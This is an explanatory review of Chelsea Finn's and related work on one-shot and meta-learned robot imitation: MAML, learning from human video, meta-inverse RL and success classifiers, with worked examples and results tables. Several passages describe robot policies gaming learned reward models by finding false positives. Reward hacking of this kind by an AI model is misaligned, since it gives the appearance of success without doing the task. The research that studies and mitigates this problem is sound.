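# Chelsea Finn's work on one-shot and meta-learned imitation from demonstrations

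## Background: imitation, reward and learning to learn

In imitation learning, a machine learns a skill from demonstrations, which are recorded performances of a task, instead of from hand-written rules. In robotics, a person may steer the robot through the task while a computer records the camera images and the robot's actions. A person may also be filmed doing the task themselves, which leaves no robot actions to record. Robots have usually needed many demonstrations of each task. Between 2017 and 2019, Chelsea Finn and her co-authors worked on reducing that number to one by first training the robot on demonstrations of many other tasks.

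Finn is an assistant professor at Stanford University and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, a company that builds large AI models for robots. She completed her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018. The main papers are these:

- March 2017: Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, introduced MAML, the algorithm on which the next four papers build.
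- September 2017: Finn, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *One-Shot Visual Imitation Learning via Meta-Learning*, applied MAML to robots that learn from one demonstration.
- January 2018: Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes*, gave the algorithm a probabilistic reading.
- February 2018: Yu, Finn and colleagues (2018), in *One-Shot Imitation from Observing Humans via Domain-Adaptive Meta-Learning*, replaced the robot demonstration with a video of a person.
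- May 2018: Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with Finn as last author, turned from copying behaviour to inferring the goal behind it.
- December 2025: Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025) returns to human video with vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a text instruction into robot actions.

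### Copying a motion and scoring an outcome

A policy is the function, here a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's recorded actions. At each moment t the recording holds an observation oₜ and an action aₜ, and training adjusts the network's weights φ to shrink the total squared error:

L(φ) = Σₜ ‖f_φ(oₜ) − aₜ‖²

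Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function that explains a set of demonstrations. A reward function scores states or actions by how well they serve the task. Xu and colleagues used the maximum-entropy version, which allows for demonstrators who sometimes act suboptimally. It assumes that the probability of a trajectory τ is proportional to exp(R(τ)), where R(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. Fitting the model means adjusting the reward function to make the demonstrated trajectories as probable as possible.

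Behavioural cloning and inverse reinforcement learning would learn different things from the same task. In *One-shot imitation from watching videos*, Yu and Finn (2018) show a person putting a peach in a red bowl. Given a recording that included actions, behavioural cloning would learn the motion, such as moving the gripper left for a given camera view and closing the fingers when the peach is between them. The policy would respond to each new image rather than replay the recording, but it would learn only what to do next. Inverse reinforcement learning would learn a score for outcomes, high when the peach lies in the red bowl and low when it lies on the table. A robot with a longer arm could still use that score, though the recorded joint movements would be useless to it. Because the score doesn't specify how to move, the robot needs a second stage, usually reinforcement learning (trial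 and error guided by the reward), to find actions that score well.

Both methods normally need many demonstrations per task, for different reasons. A camera image contains thousands of numbers, and a single recording gives a cloned policy little basis for telling the ones that matter, such as the position of the peach, from the ones that don't, such as the light on the table. Yu and Finn cite a figure of 200 demonstrations for good performance on a task as simple as reaching toward one fixed object from raw pixels. Errors also compound, because a policy that drifts slightly off the demonstrated path meets views that it never trained on, makes more errors, and drifts further. Cloning does work with enough data. *Deep Imitation Learning for Complex Manipulation Tasks from Virtual Reality Teleoperation* (2017) describes cloned policies for ten real tasks on a PR2 research robot, trained on demonstrations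 that people gave by steering the robot with virtual-reality headsets. But this training does not by itself carry over to a new task.

Inverse reinforcement learning is difficult because too many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. A neural network that scores raw images can express an enormous range of rewards, and a handful of demonstrations rules out few of them. Xu and colleagues give the example of opening doors, where a demonstrator would have to cover every type of door knob. Earlier researchers narrowed the range by designing a few relevant features by hand and learning only how to weight them, but this meant new engineering for each problem. In the imitation paper of September 2017, Finn and colleagues sound more optimistic. They say that inverse reinforcement learning can reduce the number of demonstrations, though the robot then needs further experience of its own to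 optimise the reward. The two papers probably differ less than they seem to, because a few demonstrations can be much more useful when an engineer has already narrowed the choice of rewards than when the reward has to be learned from pixels.

### The demonstration as an input

*One-Shot Imitation Learning* (Duan, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) named and formalized the problem of performing a new task after a single demonstration of it. Its policy, written π(a | o, d), chooses an action a from the current observation o and a demonstration d of the same task in a different starting arrangement. Training uses only supervised learning. For each sampled task, the network receives one full demonstration and an observation from a second, and learns to predict the action recorded at that point in the second. Because the starting arrangements differ, the network can't succeed by replaying the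 first demonstration and has to infer the task from it.

Their tasks were to stack two to ten blocks into specified towers with a simulated seven-jointed arm. They trained on 140 block layouts, with 1,000 demonstrations of each from a scripted controller, and tested on 43 others. The network combined recurrent cells, which carry a memory forward as they process a sequence, with attention, which computes how much weight to give each part of the input. Attention uses the current positions of the blocks to pick out the moments of the demonstration that match the current stage of the task. During one six-stage task, the weights peaked in roughly six places.

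In these experiments, the final arrangement of the blocks identifies the task completely, so Duan and colleagues also trained a version that received only the last state of the demonstration. On short tasks it did as well as the full version, and both were nearly perfect. On longer tasks the full version did better, possibly because the final state doesn't show which block to stack first. In a much simpler test, where a point had to travel to one of several landmarks, a network given only the last state generalised perfectly, while a plain recurrent network that read the entire demonstration overfitted as landmarks were added. How much of the demonstration is worth using seems to depend on whether the steps contain information that the final state lacks.

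The approach was limited in practice because it used 140,000 demonstrations and gave the network the exact coordinates of the blocks instead of images. The paper claims in its introduction that demonstrations can communicate nearly any manipulation task unambiguously, but proposes in its conclusion using several when one leaves the objective unclear.

In this design, the weights stay fixed after training, and the demonstration is an additional input. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Robots*, count one-shot imitation as one of two historical roots of what roboticists now call in-context learning. Finn's early work instead updated the weights by training briefly on the demonstration.

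### Model-agnostic meta-learning

Meta-learning trains a model on many tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data. These are called the meta-training tasks, and researchers test the model on held-out tasks that were not used in training. MAML, short for model-agnostic meta-learning, searches for starting weights from which one or a few steps of gradient descent on a new task work well. Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network. Each step computes the direction in which the loss (the measure of error) falls fastest and moves the weights a little that way. "Model-agnostic" means that the method works with any model trained by gradient descent, without a special architecture.

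With θ for the starting weights, one round of training runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of meta-training tasks, and for each task take two separate portions of its data.
2. Inner step: compute the loss L on the first portion and move the weights once, θ' = θ − α∇L(θ), where α is the step size. Every task in the batch gets its own θ', and all of them start from the same θ.
3. Outer loss: compute L(θ') on the second portion, which the inner step did not use.
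4. Add up the outer losses over the batch and move θ in the direction that reduces the total. Then discard the adapted weights and start again with a new batch.

For robot imitation, the two portions are two demonstrations of the same task, and L is the behavioural cloning loss. The second demonstration matters because a policy can fit the first by memorising it. Evaluating the adapted policy on the second demonstration favours starting weights from which a gradient step on one demonstration also helps when the scene is arranged differently. After training, only the inner step remains. The robot gets one demonstration of a new task, updates its policy with one or a few gradient steps, and acts.

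Step 4 is unusual because the update has to differentiate through the inner step. The loss depends on θ', which depends on θ through a gradient. With a single weight, the chain rule gives the slope of the outer loss as (1 − αL″(θ)) · L′(θ'), where L″ is the curvature of the loss. Finn and colleagues call this a gradient through a gradient in the MAML paper. It requires an additional backward pass through the network, and they also tried a first-order version that needs less computation because it leaves out the curvature factor.

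To see what the procedure optimises, take a model with one weight, θ, and two tasks. Task 1 has the loss ½θ², which is lowest at 0, and task 2 has the loss ½·9(θ − 10)², which is lowest at 10. Let the step size α be 0.1, and let both portions of a task's data give the same loss, to isolate the effect of the step. One gradient step on task 1 turns θ into 0.9θ, which covers a tenth of the distance to the minimum. One step on task 2 covers nine tenths of the distance, because its loss curves nine times as sharply.

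Ordinary training on both tasks minimises the summed loss, ½θ² + 4.5(θ − 10)², which gives θ = 9. MAML minimises the summed loss after the gradient step, 0.405θ² + 0.045(θ − 10)², which gives θ = 1.

| Training method | Start θ | Total loss before the step | Task 1 after the step | Task 2 after the step | Total after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed loss | 9 | 45 | 32.805 | 0.045 | 32.85 |
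| First-order MAML | 5 | 125 | 10.125 | 1.125 | 11.25 |
| MAML | 1 | 365 | 0.405 | 3.645 | 4.05 |

Before any adaptation, the MAML start is about eight times worse than the ordinary one (365 against 45), but after one step it is about eight times better. MAML chooses the start only for its performance after adaptation. It starts near the minimum of the task on which gradient descent makes slow progress and relies on the step to approach the minimum of the quick task. With unlimited steps, gradient descent would reach each task's minimum from either start, so the choice matters only because adaptation is short.

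*On the Convergence Theory of Gradient-Based Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning Algorithms* (2019) makes the same point for tasks in general, that the MAML solution lies closer to tasks that are likely to come up and hard for gradient descent. *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?* (2020) adds that, for pairs of linear regression tasks, MAML's advantage fades if the two curvatures are nearly equal or if one is tiny compared with the other. In the second case, the loss on the flat task is negligible, so that task has little effect on either method's solution.

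A MAML-trained policy may therefore be useless until it adapts to a demonstration, unlike a policy trained to do reasonably well on all tasks at once. In the MAML paper's reinforcement learning experiments, Finn and colleagues found that their starting weights led to much faster learning than those from ordinary pretraining.

### The starting weights as a prior

The original case for MAML was experimental. Grant and colleagues added a statistical justification by interpreting θ as the centre of a Bayesian prior. A prior is a probability distribution over a model's parameters before seeing the task's data, and combining it with those data gives a posterior. Taking only a few steps from θ has the same effect as a prior, because it balances fitting the new data against keeping the parameters close to θ.

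For linear regression with squared error the match is exact. Drawing on a result from 1996, Grant and colleagues showed that k gradient steps from θ land on the parameters φ that minimise

‖y − Xφ‖² + (φ − θ)ᵀQ⁻¹(φ − θ)

where X and y are the inputs and targets of the new task. These are the most probable parameters under a bell-shaped prior with its centre at θ and a spread given by Q. The same holds for any quadratic loss with a minimum. For a single weight and a loss of curvature h, the variance of the prior is ((1 − αh)⁻ᵏ − 1)/h, provided that αh is below 1.

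In the example above, one step on task 2 takes the weight from 1 to 9.1. The formula gives a prior variance of 1, so the most probable value is also 9.1, the average of the task's optimum (10) and the prior's centre (1), weighted 9 to 1. For task 1, the prior variance is only 1/9, and the step takes the weight from 1 to 0.9. The two tasks' priors therefore have the same centre but different widths, whereas a Bayesian would normally fix the whole prior before knowing the task. Taking more steps widens the prior and gives the data more influence.

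Deep networks do not have quadratic losses, so a few gradient steps need not end at the highest peak of the posterior, and the Bayesian interpretation is a rough guide. It still shaped how the later papers describe imitation. Yu and colleagues treat learning from a human video as inference from one piece of evidence, which needs a rich prior about the physical world and the outcomes a person might want. Xu and colleagues note that people can often guess a stranger's goal from one or two observations because they have years of experience with how others do similar things.

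On this view, most of what the robot knows about a new task comes from the old ones. If all its meta-training tasks consisted of putting objects in containers, it needs the demonstration with the peach mainly to learn which object to move and which container to use. This is why one demonstration can be enough, and why the methods assume that new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones. The prior would hardly cover a task that required washing the peach first.

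MAML keeps a single point in parameter space, whereas a full Bayesian treatment would average over all the parameters that the data leave plausible. Grant and colleagues warn that this approximation can be poor when the posterior has no sharp peak, and they propose a correction that accounts for the curvature around that point. This matters for imitation because a demonstration that fits two goals equally well can produce such a posterior, and the gradient step still returns one policy.

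## Adapting a robot's policy to one demonstration

Finn and colleagues tested this procedure on a real PR2 robot in 2017. The robot held an item in its gripper in front of three containers and had to learn from one demonstration which container to use. Neither the item nor the correct container had appeared in training, and the containers were in different places than in the demonstration.

To collect training data, people steered the robot with a motion controller and a virtual-reality headset. Each task consisted of one item and three containers, which they rearranged eight times. This produced 1,293 demonstrations with about 100 objects, and the researchers kept 96 of the demonstrations for validation. Meta-training used pairs of demonstrations of the same task, one for the inner step and one for the outer loss. The inner step here consisted of five small gradient steps.

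The policy network turned each camera image into a set of two-dimensional points marking the positions of visual features. It combined these points with the position of the arm and computed the velocity of the gripper. Finn and colleagues also made a small change that helps such a network adapt. An ordinary layer computes y = Wx + b from its input x. They added a learned vector z with its own weights:

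y = W₁x + W₂z + b

Because z does not depend on the input, W₂z only acts as part of the bias, and adding it doesn't let the network represent anything new. But it does change the effect of a gradient step. If z and b start at zero, and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, one step changes the total bias, W₂z + b, by −α(g + W₂W₂ᵀg) instead of −αg. Meta-training can adjust W₂ so that the bias moves further in the directions that help.

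The adapted policy placed the item correctly 90% of the time across 18 tasks with four trials each. Finn and colleagues trained two other networks on the same data. One was a recurrent network that took the demonstration as an input, as in the work of Duan and colleagues, and the other received only the demonstration's final image. Both scored 25%, no better than picking one of the three containers at random. The researchers attributed this to the modest amount of data, since earlier work with recurrent networks had used 10,000 demonstrations or more. The result is therefore evidence for gradient adaptation when demonstrations are scarce, but it doesn't show which approach is better with more data.

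The researchers hand-coded the gripper to open at the end of each attempt. During training, an additional loss taught the network to predict the position of the correct container from the first image, and later layers took this prediction as input.

### Adapting without recorded actions

Behavioural cloning needs the demonstrator's actions, which a video does not contain. Finn and colleagues got around this by giving the network two final layers, or heads. One head was used only in the inner step, where it contributed to this loss:

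Σₜ ‖Wyₜ + b − aₜ‖²

Here yₜ is the last hidden layer's activations at time t, aₜ is the recorded action, and W and b are the weights of the head used in the inner step. The other head controls the robot after adaptation, so the inner-step head does not have to predict actions accurately. Meta-training adjusts W and b so that the gradient of this loss improves the policy, which means the loss itself is learned. The learned loss helped even when actions were available, raising success in a simulated pushing task from 80.63% to 85.81%.

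To adapt from video without actions, the researchers removed the action aₜ from the inner loss, leaving Σₜ ‖Wyₜ + b‖². The outer loss still used recorded actions, but only during meta-training.

In the pushing task, a simulated arm had to push one of two objects to a target. Finn and colleagues trained on 9,200 demonstrations and ran 444 trials with new objects. Success fell from 85.81% to 72.52% when the demonstration lacked actions, and to 66.44% when it also lacked the arm's position and consisted only of video. Using five videos instead of one raised the video-only success rate to 70.50%. On a real PR2 robot, placing from video alone succeeded 68.33% of the time, though the videos still showed the robot itself and were filmed with its own camera.

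In a later test, the video-only version did no better than chance. James, Bloesch and Davison (2018), in *Task-Embedded Control Networks for Few-Shot Imitation Learning*, ran the published code on a simulated task in which an arm had to reach for one of three coloured targets. It succeeded 29.36% of the time, against 33% for choosing a target at random. Their own network compressed the first and last frames of the video into a short vector, which the policy took as an input. It succeeded 86.31% of the time, so the video contained information that the learned loss had not extracted.

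### Learning from a video of a person

A video of a person adds domain shift, meaning that the body, viewpoint and scene in the demonstration differ from the robot's. Even a perfect record of the person's movements would not help much, because a human arm and a robot arm need different commands to do the same task.

In 2018, Yu and colleagues dealt with this by using a human video in the inner step and a robot demonstration of the same task in the outer loss. They called the method domain-adaptive meta-learning. With dʰ for the human video and dʳ for the robot demonstration, each round of training does the following:

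1. Adapt the policy to the video: φ = θ − α∇L_ψ(θ, dʰ).
2. Compute the behavioural cloning loss of the adapted policy φ on dʳ.
3. Change both θ and ψ to reduce that loss.

L_ψ is a learned adaptation loss, a small neural network with its own weights ψ. The two recordings must show the same target object, but Yu and colleagues note that they can differ in length, timing and the objects' starting positions. After training, the robot needs only step 1 to adapt to a new video.

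A loss that never receives an action can still improve a robot's actions, as a simple example shows. Suppose that a red and a blue object lie on a table, and that a single policy weight w decides where the robot reaches, with 1 meaning red and −1 meaning blue. Training starts from w = 0. Let m be a feature of the video that equals 1 if the red object moved and −1 if the blue one did. Let the learned loss be L_ψ = −ψmw, where ψ is one trainable number.

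The slope of this loss with respect to w is −ψm, so one gradient step from w = 0 gives w' = αψm. The robot demonstration shows the arm reaching for the correct object, so w' should equal m. The outer error, (αψm − m)², is zero when ψ = 1/α. With this ψ, a gradient step directs the robot to whichever object moved in the video, even though L_ψ contains no actions, because the outer loss supplied them during training. The policy can already reach, and the inner gradient only has to select the right object.

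In *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019) applied the same principle more generally, using information available only in training to shape a loss that later works without it. Such a loss doesn't measure success, however. In the example, training sets only the slope of L_ψ, so a low value does not mean that the robot has done what the person wanted, and the robot could not use L_ψ as a reward function.

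The example also shows why the loss has to combine several frames. A single image is not enough to determine m, because an object that someone has just pushed looks the same as one that was there all along. The 2017 loss processed each frame separately and added up the results. Yu and colleagues instead used filters that each spanned ten frames. They sampled 40 frames from each three-to-eight-second recording, ran the policy network on them, and passed its internal activations through the filters. The filters operated on both the visual feature points and the last hidden layer, so the gradient could directly change which objects the network tracked.

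Yu and colleagues trained a PR2 on three kinds of task: placing a held item in one of three containers (1,293 robot demonstrations), pushing one of two objects (640), and picking up an item and placing it in one of three containers (1,008). For each task, they used as many human videos as robot demonstrations. They tested each task on 12 to 15 new objects, with three trials per object and a new person in the videos.

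| Method | Placing | Pushing | Pick-and-place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, video as input | 33.3% | 33.3% | 5.6% |
| Final image as input | 36.1% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Learned loss, single frames | 76.7% | 27.8% | 11.1% |
| Learned loss across frames | 93.8% | 88.9% | 80.0% |

On a second robot, a Sawyer arm that people had taught by moving it by hand, placing succeeded 77.8% of the time.

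Combining frames seems to help more when the demonstrator is a person than when it is a robot. In simulated pushing with robot videos, it raised success by 14 percentage points, from 66.44% to 80.63%. On the real arm with human videos, it raised pushing success by 61 points. The two experiments also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

To help the robot learn pushing and pick-and-place, the people giving robot demonstrations marked the moment when the gripper first touched the object, and the network learned to predict the gripper's position at that moment. The researchers also trained a separate network for each kind of task, so a video only had to show which object or container to use, not whether to push or place.

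### Misreading the task and failing to carry it out

A robot's success rate depends on both working out what the person did and physically doing it. Yu and colleagues assessed these abilities separately in a pushing experiment. They filmed people in a different room, with a phone camera at a different angle and ten table surfaces, and trained the robot on these videos. They then tested it with new objects, on one background from the training videos and two new ones. When an attempt failed, they recorded whether the robot had chosen the wrong object or had clearly chosen the right one but pushed it badly. Each row below covers 33 trials.

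| Background in the human video | Successes | Wrong object | Right object, failed push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 27 | 1 | 5 |
| New background 1 | 22 | 5 | 6 |
| New background 2 | 24 | 4 | 5 |

This is the most informative measurement in the two papers, because it separates what the video conveyed from how well the robot could push. When the robot chose the right object, it succeeded in 84% of trials on the familiar background and 81% on the new ones. Similar rates are expected, since the background of the human video doesn't affect the physics of pushing. The new backgrounds mainly affected the choice of object, which was wrong in 9 of 66 trials, compared with 1 of 33 on the familiar background.

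These numbers are small. If the background made no difference and the trials were independent, a gap at least this large in the same direction would occur about one time in eleven. The count of wrong objects may also understate how often the robot misread the video. With two objects on the table, a robot that guessed would be right half the time, so nine wrong choices could reflect about eighteen guesses. Yu and colleagues expected more varied backgrounds in training to reduce these errors.

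Dasari, a co-author of the 2018 paper, and Gupta later ran a similar test on its method in *Transformers for One-Shot Visual Imitation* (2020). In their simulation, one robot moved one of four objects to one of four bins, and a different robot had to do the same after seeing the demonstration. Reaching for an object is physically easy, so they treated a failure to reach the right one as a failure to understand the video. The 2018 method reached the right object in 36.9% of trials, lifted it in 10.6% and put it in the right bin in 6.9%. By this measure, about two thirds of its failures came from misreading the task, compared with 10 of 26 in the original pushing experiment.

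Dasari and Gupta's own network used attention to compare the video with the robot's current view, and completed 88.8% of trials. With objects it had not seen in training, it picked up the right object half the time, but overall success fell to 23% because it often chose the wrong bin.

Researchers still analyse robot failures this way. *From Watch to Imagine* (2025), which describes a newer system that follows human demonstrations, separates misread intentions from execution failures and finds execution failures more common. *WorldFailBench* (2026) adds a category for failures that an observer can't classify, for instance because something blocks the camera's view at the decisive moment. It also cautions that these labels describe visible behaviour and do not establish what went wrong inside the policy. This also applies to the 2018 counts, since a robot that misses both objects may have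 misjudged either the task or the movement.

### New objects, familiar motions

Yu and colleagues showed that the robot could handle new objects after one video. They acknowledged that the main limit of their results was that they had not shown it could learn an entirely new motion, and they expected more data and a larger network to help. Yu and Finn named using many different tools or playing different sports as a natural next step.

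In *Towards More Generalizable One-shot Visual Imitation Learning*, Mandi, Liu and colleagues (2021) built seven simulated tasks, including opening doors, pressing buttons and stacking blocks, and trained a version of the 2018 method on all of them together. It succeeded at pressing buttons 1.7% of the time, down from 62.8% when trained on that task alone, and its success rate did not exceed 10.8% on any task. Their own method did much better on the tasks it was trained on. But when they left a task out of training and then gave the method one demonstration of it, it succeeded at most 15% of the time, and never on three of the six tasks they tried.

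The 2018 method also scored zero on Mandi and colleagues' version of pick-and-place, even when trained only on that task. They suspect the difference from the original results comes from the variety of training objects, since the original experiments used hundreds of objects and theirs used four. This fits with how meta-learning works, because a network can do well on a thousand demonstrations with four objects without learning how to identify a fifth from a video. However, both retests changed the original network, so they may understate what it could do.

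Collecting varied demonstrations on a real robot took a lot of time. Yu and colleagues needed only about ten recordings per object, far fewer than ordinary imitation learning requires, but several thousand in total. Bonardi, James and Davison (2019), in *Learning One-Shot Imitation from Humans without Humans*, estimated that the 2,586 recordings for the placing task had taken tens of hours of researchers' time. They instead trained their robot entirely in simulation, using an animated human arm and randomly varying its appearance, lighting and surroundings. The robot could then follow a video of a real person, and they reported results similar to those of the system trained on real recordings.

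In *One-Shot Hierarchical Imitation Learning of Compound Visuomotor Tasks* (2018), Yu, Abbeel and colleagues, with Finn as last author, extended the method to tasks with several steps. They trained a network to estimate how much of a step a video had shown so far, using only each frame's position in its recording as the label. This network divided a new human video into steps, and the robot adapted a separate policy to each one. A similar network estimated the robot's own progress to determine when it should switch to the next policy. The robot now had to infer from the video which skills to use and in what order, as well as which objects to use them on, although every individual skill had appeared in training. A real PR2 robot picked up an item, placed it in the right container and pushed that container aside in 10 of 20 trials. When it had to push a different container, it succeeded in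 7 of 20. Most failures occurred in imitating individual steps, and in the accompanying simulations the main difficulty was grasping.

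## Inferring the goal behind a demonstration

A robot that picks the right object after one video may still have learned the wrong task. Suppose a person puts a peach in a red bowl at the left end of a table. The person may want the peach in that bowl, or may want it at that spot and not care about the bowl. Both goals fit the video equally well. If nine in ten similar training tasks were about containers, the robot should assign a 90% probability to the bowl before the demonstration and the same probability after it. Ten more demonstrations with the bowl in the same place would not change that probability.

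A second demonstration with the bowl at the right end can distinguish the two goals, because they now require different movements. If people always do what they intend, one such demonstration is conclusive. If they slip one time in twenty, seeing the peach go into the moved bowl raises the probability that the bowl is the goal from 90% to 99.4%. Seeing it go to the old spot lowers that probability only to 32%, because a person with the more common goal could have slipped. A prior learned from other tasks therefore reduces the number of demonstrations needed from people with common goals but increases it for people with unusual ones.

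### Learning a reward function from a few demonstrations

Xu and colleagues built a prior of this kind for reward functions. They used MAML to train a network that computes rewards instead of actions, using the maximum-entropy loss, which falls as the demonstrated paths become more probable.

For each state and action, the gradient is the difference between how often the demonstrator visited them and how often a planner would visit them under the current reward. Suppose two bowls each have a reward of zero. The planner chooses paths with probability proportional to exp(reward), so it goes to each bowl half the time. The demonstrator always goes to the red one. A gradient step of size 1 raises the red bowl's reward to 0.5 and lowers the blue bowl's to −0.5, after which the planner chooses red 73% of the time.

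Computing the planner's visits requires the environment's dynamics, meaning the probability that each action leads to each next state. Xu and colleagues worked with simulated grids, where these are known, and left unknown dynamics to future work. This is a serious restriction for a real robot arm, since nobody knows the probability of every outcome when a gripper squeezes an object.

In their first experiment, an agent crossed a landscape seen from above. Each task used three images of buildings or characters from the game StarCraft, one as the destination and two as obstacles. Demonstrations took place in one layout, and the researchers tested the learned reward in another. A reward function that started from meta-learned parameters worked well with fewer than ten demonstrations, whereas one trained from scratch needed 20 or more to match it.

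In the second experiment, an agent in simulated houses had to go to an object or place, or pick up an object and carry it somewhere else. The researchers trained on 1,004 tasks and gave five demonstrations of each new task. The table shows success rates on 236 held-out tasks in the training houses.

| Method | Pick up and carry | Navigate | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.4% | 8.2% | 4.3% |
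| Inverse reinforcement learning after ordinary pretraining | 37.3% | 83.7% | 60.8% |
| Inverse reinforcement learning from scratch | 42.4% | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Meta-learned start, before adaptation | 6.0% | 35.3% | 20.7% |
| Meta-learned start, after adaptation | 52.3% | 90.7% | 77.3% |

The adapted reward's 77.3% total is probably too high. In the other rows, the total is about halfway between the results for the two kinds of task, as expected if the test set had similar numbers of each. The same mix would give the adapted reward about 72%, reducing its lead over learning from scratch from about twelve points to six. Most of the benefit is in the harder carrying tasks. Ordinary pretraining did worse than no pretraining, so the gain came from training for adaptation, not just from seeing more tasks.

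The low score for behavioural cloning is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because the reward-based methods could plan with the true dynamics of the house, while the cloned policy had only five demonstrations to learn from. The reward network also received images with every object's class labelled, so it did not have to learn to recognise objects such as cups.

Xu and colleagues connect this work to AI safety. They cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper on accidents in machine learning, when discussing how hard it is to write a reward function by hand, and give the example of a robot cleaning a house with children in it. Their funders included Open Philanthropy, which supports AI safety research.

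### Recognising a finished task

In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018), Xie, Singh and colleagues, with Finn as last author, built a system that learned a goal from five images of the finished task, without a demonstration of the movement. The system trained a network, called a success classifier, to estimate the probability that an image shows the task completed, and used this estimate as the reward.

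An ordinary classifier would learn little from five successes alone, because it could fit them by labelling every image a success. Xie and colleagues solved this with MAML. The inner step used only successes, but the outer loss tested the adapted classifier on both successes and failures from the same task. Training therefore favoured starting weights from which the classifier could learn to reject failures after seeing only a few successes. For a task such as placing a fork to the right of a plate, they photographed objects in many arrangements with the robot's arm in random positions, so that the classifier would learn to ignore the arm.

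In a simulated navigation test, an agent trained by reinforcement learning to approach the object shown in the five images succeeded in 77.8% of 45 trials. When the reward was instead the similarity between the current image and the examples, the success rate was 33% when the images were compared pixel by pixel and 44% when compressed versions were compared. The target objects had all appeared in training, but in other combinations.

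In the rope experiment, a simulated gripper had to arrange a string of pearls into the shape shown in five images. Over 30 tasks, the median distance from the correct shape was 0.27 with the learned classifier, 0.54 with pixel comparison and 0.16 with a reward computed from the pearls' true positions. When the policy did badly, reinforcement learning had usually maximised the classifier's score by finding arrangements that the classifier wrongly rated as successes.

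This happens because reinforcement learning searches for high scores, and a false positive scores as high as a real success. Suppose a classifier wrongly accepts one failed state in a thousand. It would look excellent on a test set, but a search through ten thousand failed states would find about ten such errors, and training would steer the policy towards them. A classifier may therefore be too inaccurate to train a robot even if it is accurate enough to judge the robot's work.

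Xie and colleagues tried to limit false positives by setting the reward to zero when the classifier's estimated probability of success was below a threshold. Above the threshold, the reward was the estimated probability itself. They chose the threshold using a separate set of tasks. Thresholding removes false positives when the classifier is unsure, but it can't remove confident ones. They suggested collecting the states that the policy wrongly exploits, labelling them as failures and retraining the classifier.

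The problem persists in much larger models. Several groups now use vision-language models, which take images and text as input, to score a robot's progress without training them on the task. In one experiment in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), the predicted reward rose throughout training on an assembly task, but the policy never completed it. *SOLE-R1* (2026) attributes most failures with general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini to this problem. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer correctly.

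Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, adopted a remedy close to the one Xie and colleagues had suggested. Their network receives a demonstration and a single state and action, and estimates whether they belong to the same task. It trains on demonstrations of many tasks and, throughout reinforcement learning, on the policy's own behaviour as negative examples. A second network estimates how many steps the robot is from a state the demonstrator visited, which guides the robot back when it strays. Average success over nine simulated tasks was 81.2%, compared with 14.6% for an earlier reward model that stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. Liu and Zhang attribute the lower figure to the policy exploiting the fixed model.

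Their results also complicate the case for inferring rewards. Among the existing methods, a form of behavioural cloning had the highest average, at 40.7%, while a meta-learned reward function reached only 11.0%. Liu and Zhang attribute the reward function's low result to how much training meta-learning requires, since each method had a fixed training budget. They conclude that when demonstrations are few and conditions vary, learning a reliable reward is harder than learning a policy directly.

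### Resolving ambiguity with feedback and words

After the robot tries the task, a person can tell it whether it succeeded instead of giving another demonstration. If the robot puts the peach in the moved bowl and the person says no, the goal probably wasn't to put the peach in that bowl. In *Watch, Try, Learn* (2019), on which Finn was also last author, Zhou, Jang and colleagues trained a simulated gripper to use this kind of feedback.

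They built the ambiguity into the tasks. In one, the demonstrator pressed the left of two coloured buttons, and the buttons then swapped places. Depending on the task, the robot had to press either the button now on the left or the button of the same colour as before. The grasping and pushing demonstrations were ambiguous in a similar way.

The system used two policies. The first took the demonstration as input and made one attempt. The second took the demonstration, a recording of the attempt and a success-or-failure signal, and tried again. The researchers trained the first policy and froze it before collecting attempts for the second. Otherwise, each change to the first policy would have changed the attempts the second had to learn from.

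With exact object positions as input, the second policy succeeded 42% of the time on held-out tasks, compared with 30% for imitation from the demonstration alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning that started from a cloned policy needed about 2,500 attempts per task to reach 39%.

The researchers also sorted the outcomes of a version that used camera images. Their counts add up to 103, although they describe 100 tasks, so small differences between the counts mean little.

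| First attempt | Second attempt succeeded | Wrong object or place | Right object, but missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 20 | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong object or place | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Right object, but missed | 15 | 12 | 23 |

Of the 23 failures that turned into successes, 15 had begun with the right object but a poor movement, and only eight with a misread task. In 11 of the 24 cases where the robot first chose the wrong object or place, it did so again after learning that it had failed. The feedback helped resolve ambiguity about the task, but less than the overall improvement suggests. Zhou and colleagues point out that when the robot reaches for the right object and misses, it cannot tell from the failure signal whether it had understood the task.

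Instructions in words can also narrow down the possible goals. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) taught a robot arm how a person wanted it to carry a mug past a laptop, a table and a human. A curved path fits many rewards, such as avoiding the laptop or staying near the person. The researchers used a large language model to identify, from the person's instruction, which of 19 measurements of the scene mattered. Training then penalised the reward function if its output changed when the other measurements changed. An earlier method that simply gave the instruction to the reward network needed, on average, 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well.

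When the instruction was vague, such as "stay away", the language model compared the demonstrated path with the shortest one to work out what the person was avoiding. It recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. A detour is informative because the person passed up an easier path, whereas a straight path would have left most of these preferences unclear.

### From robot tasks to human goals

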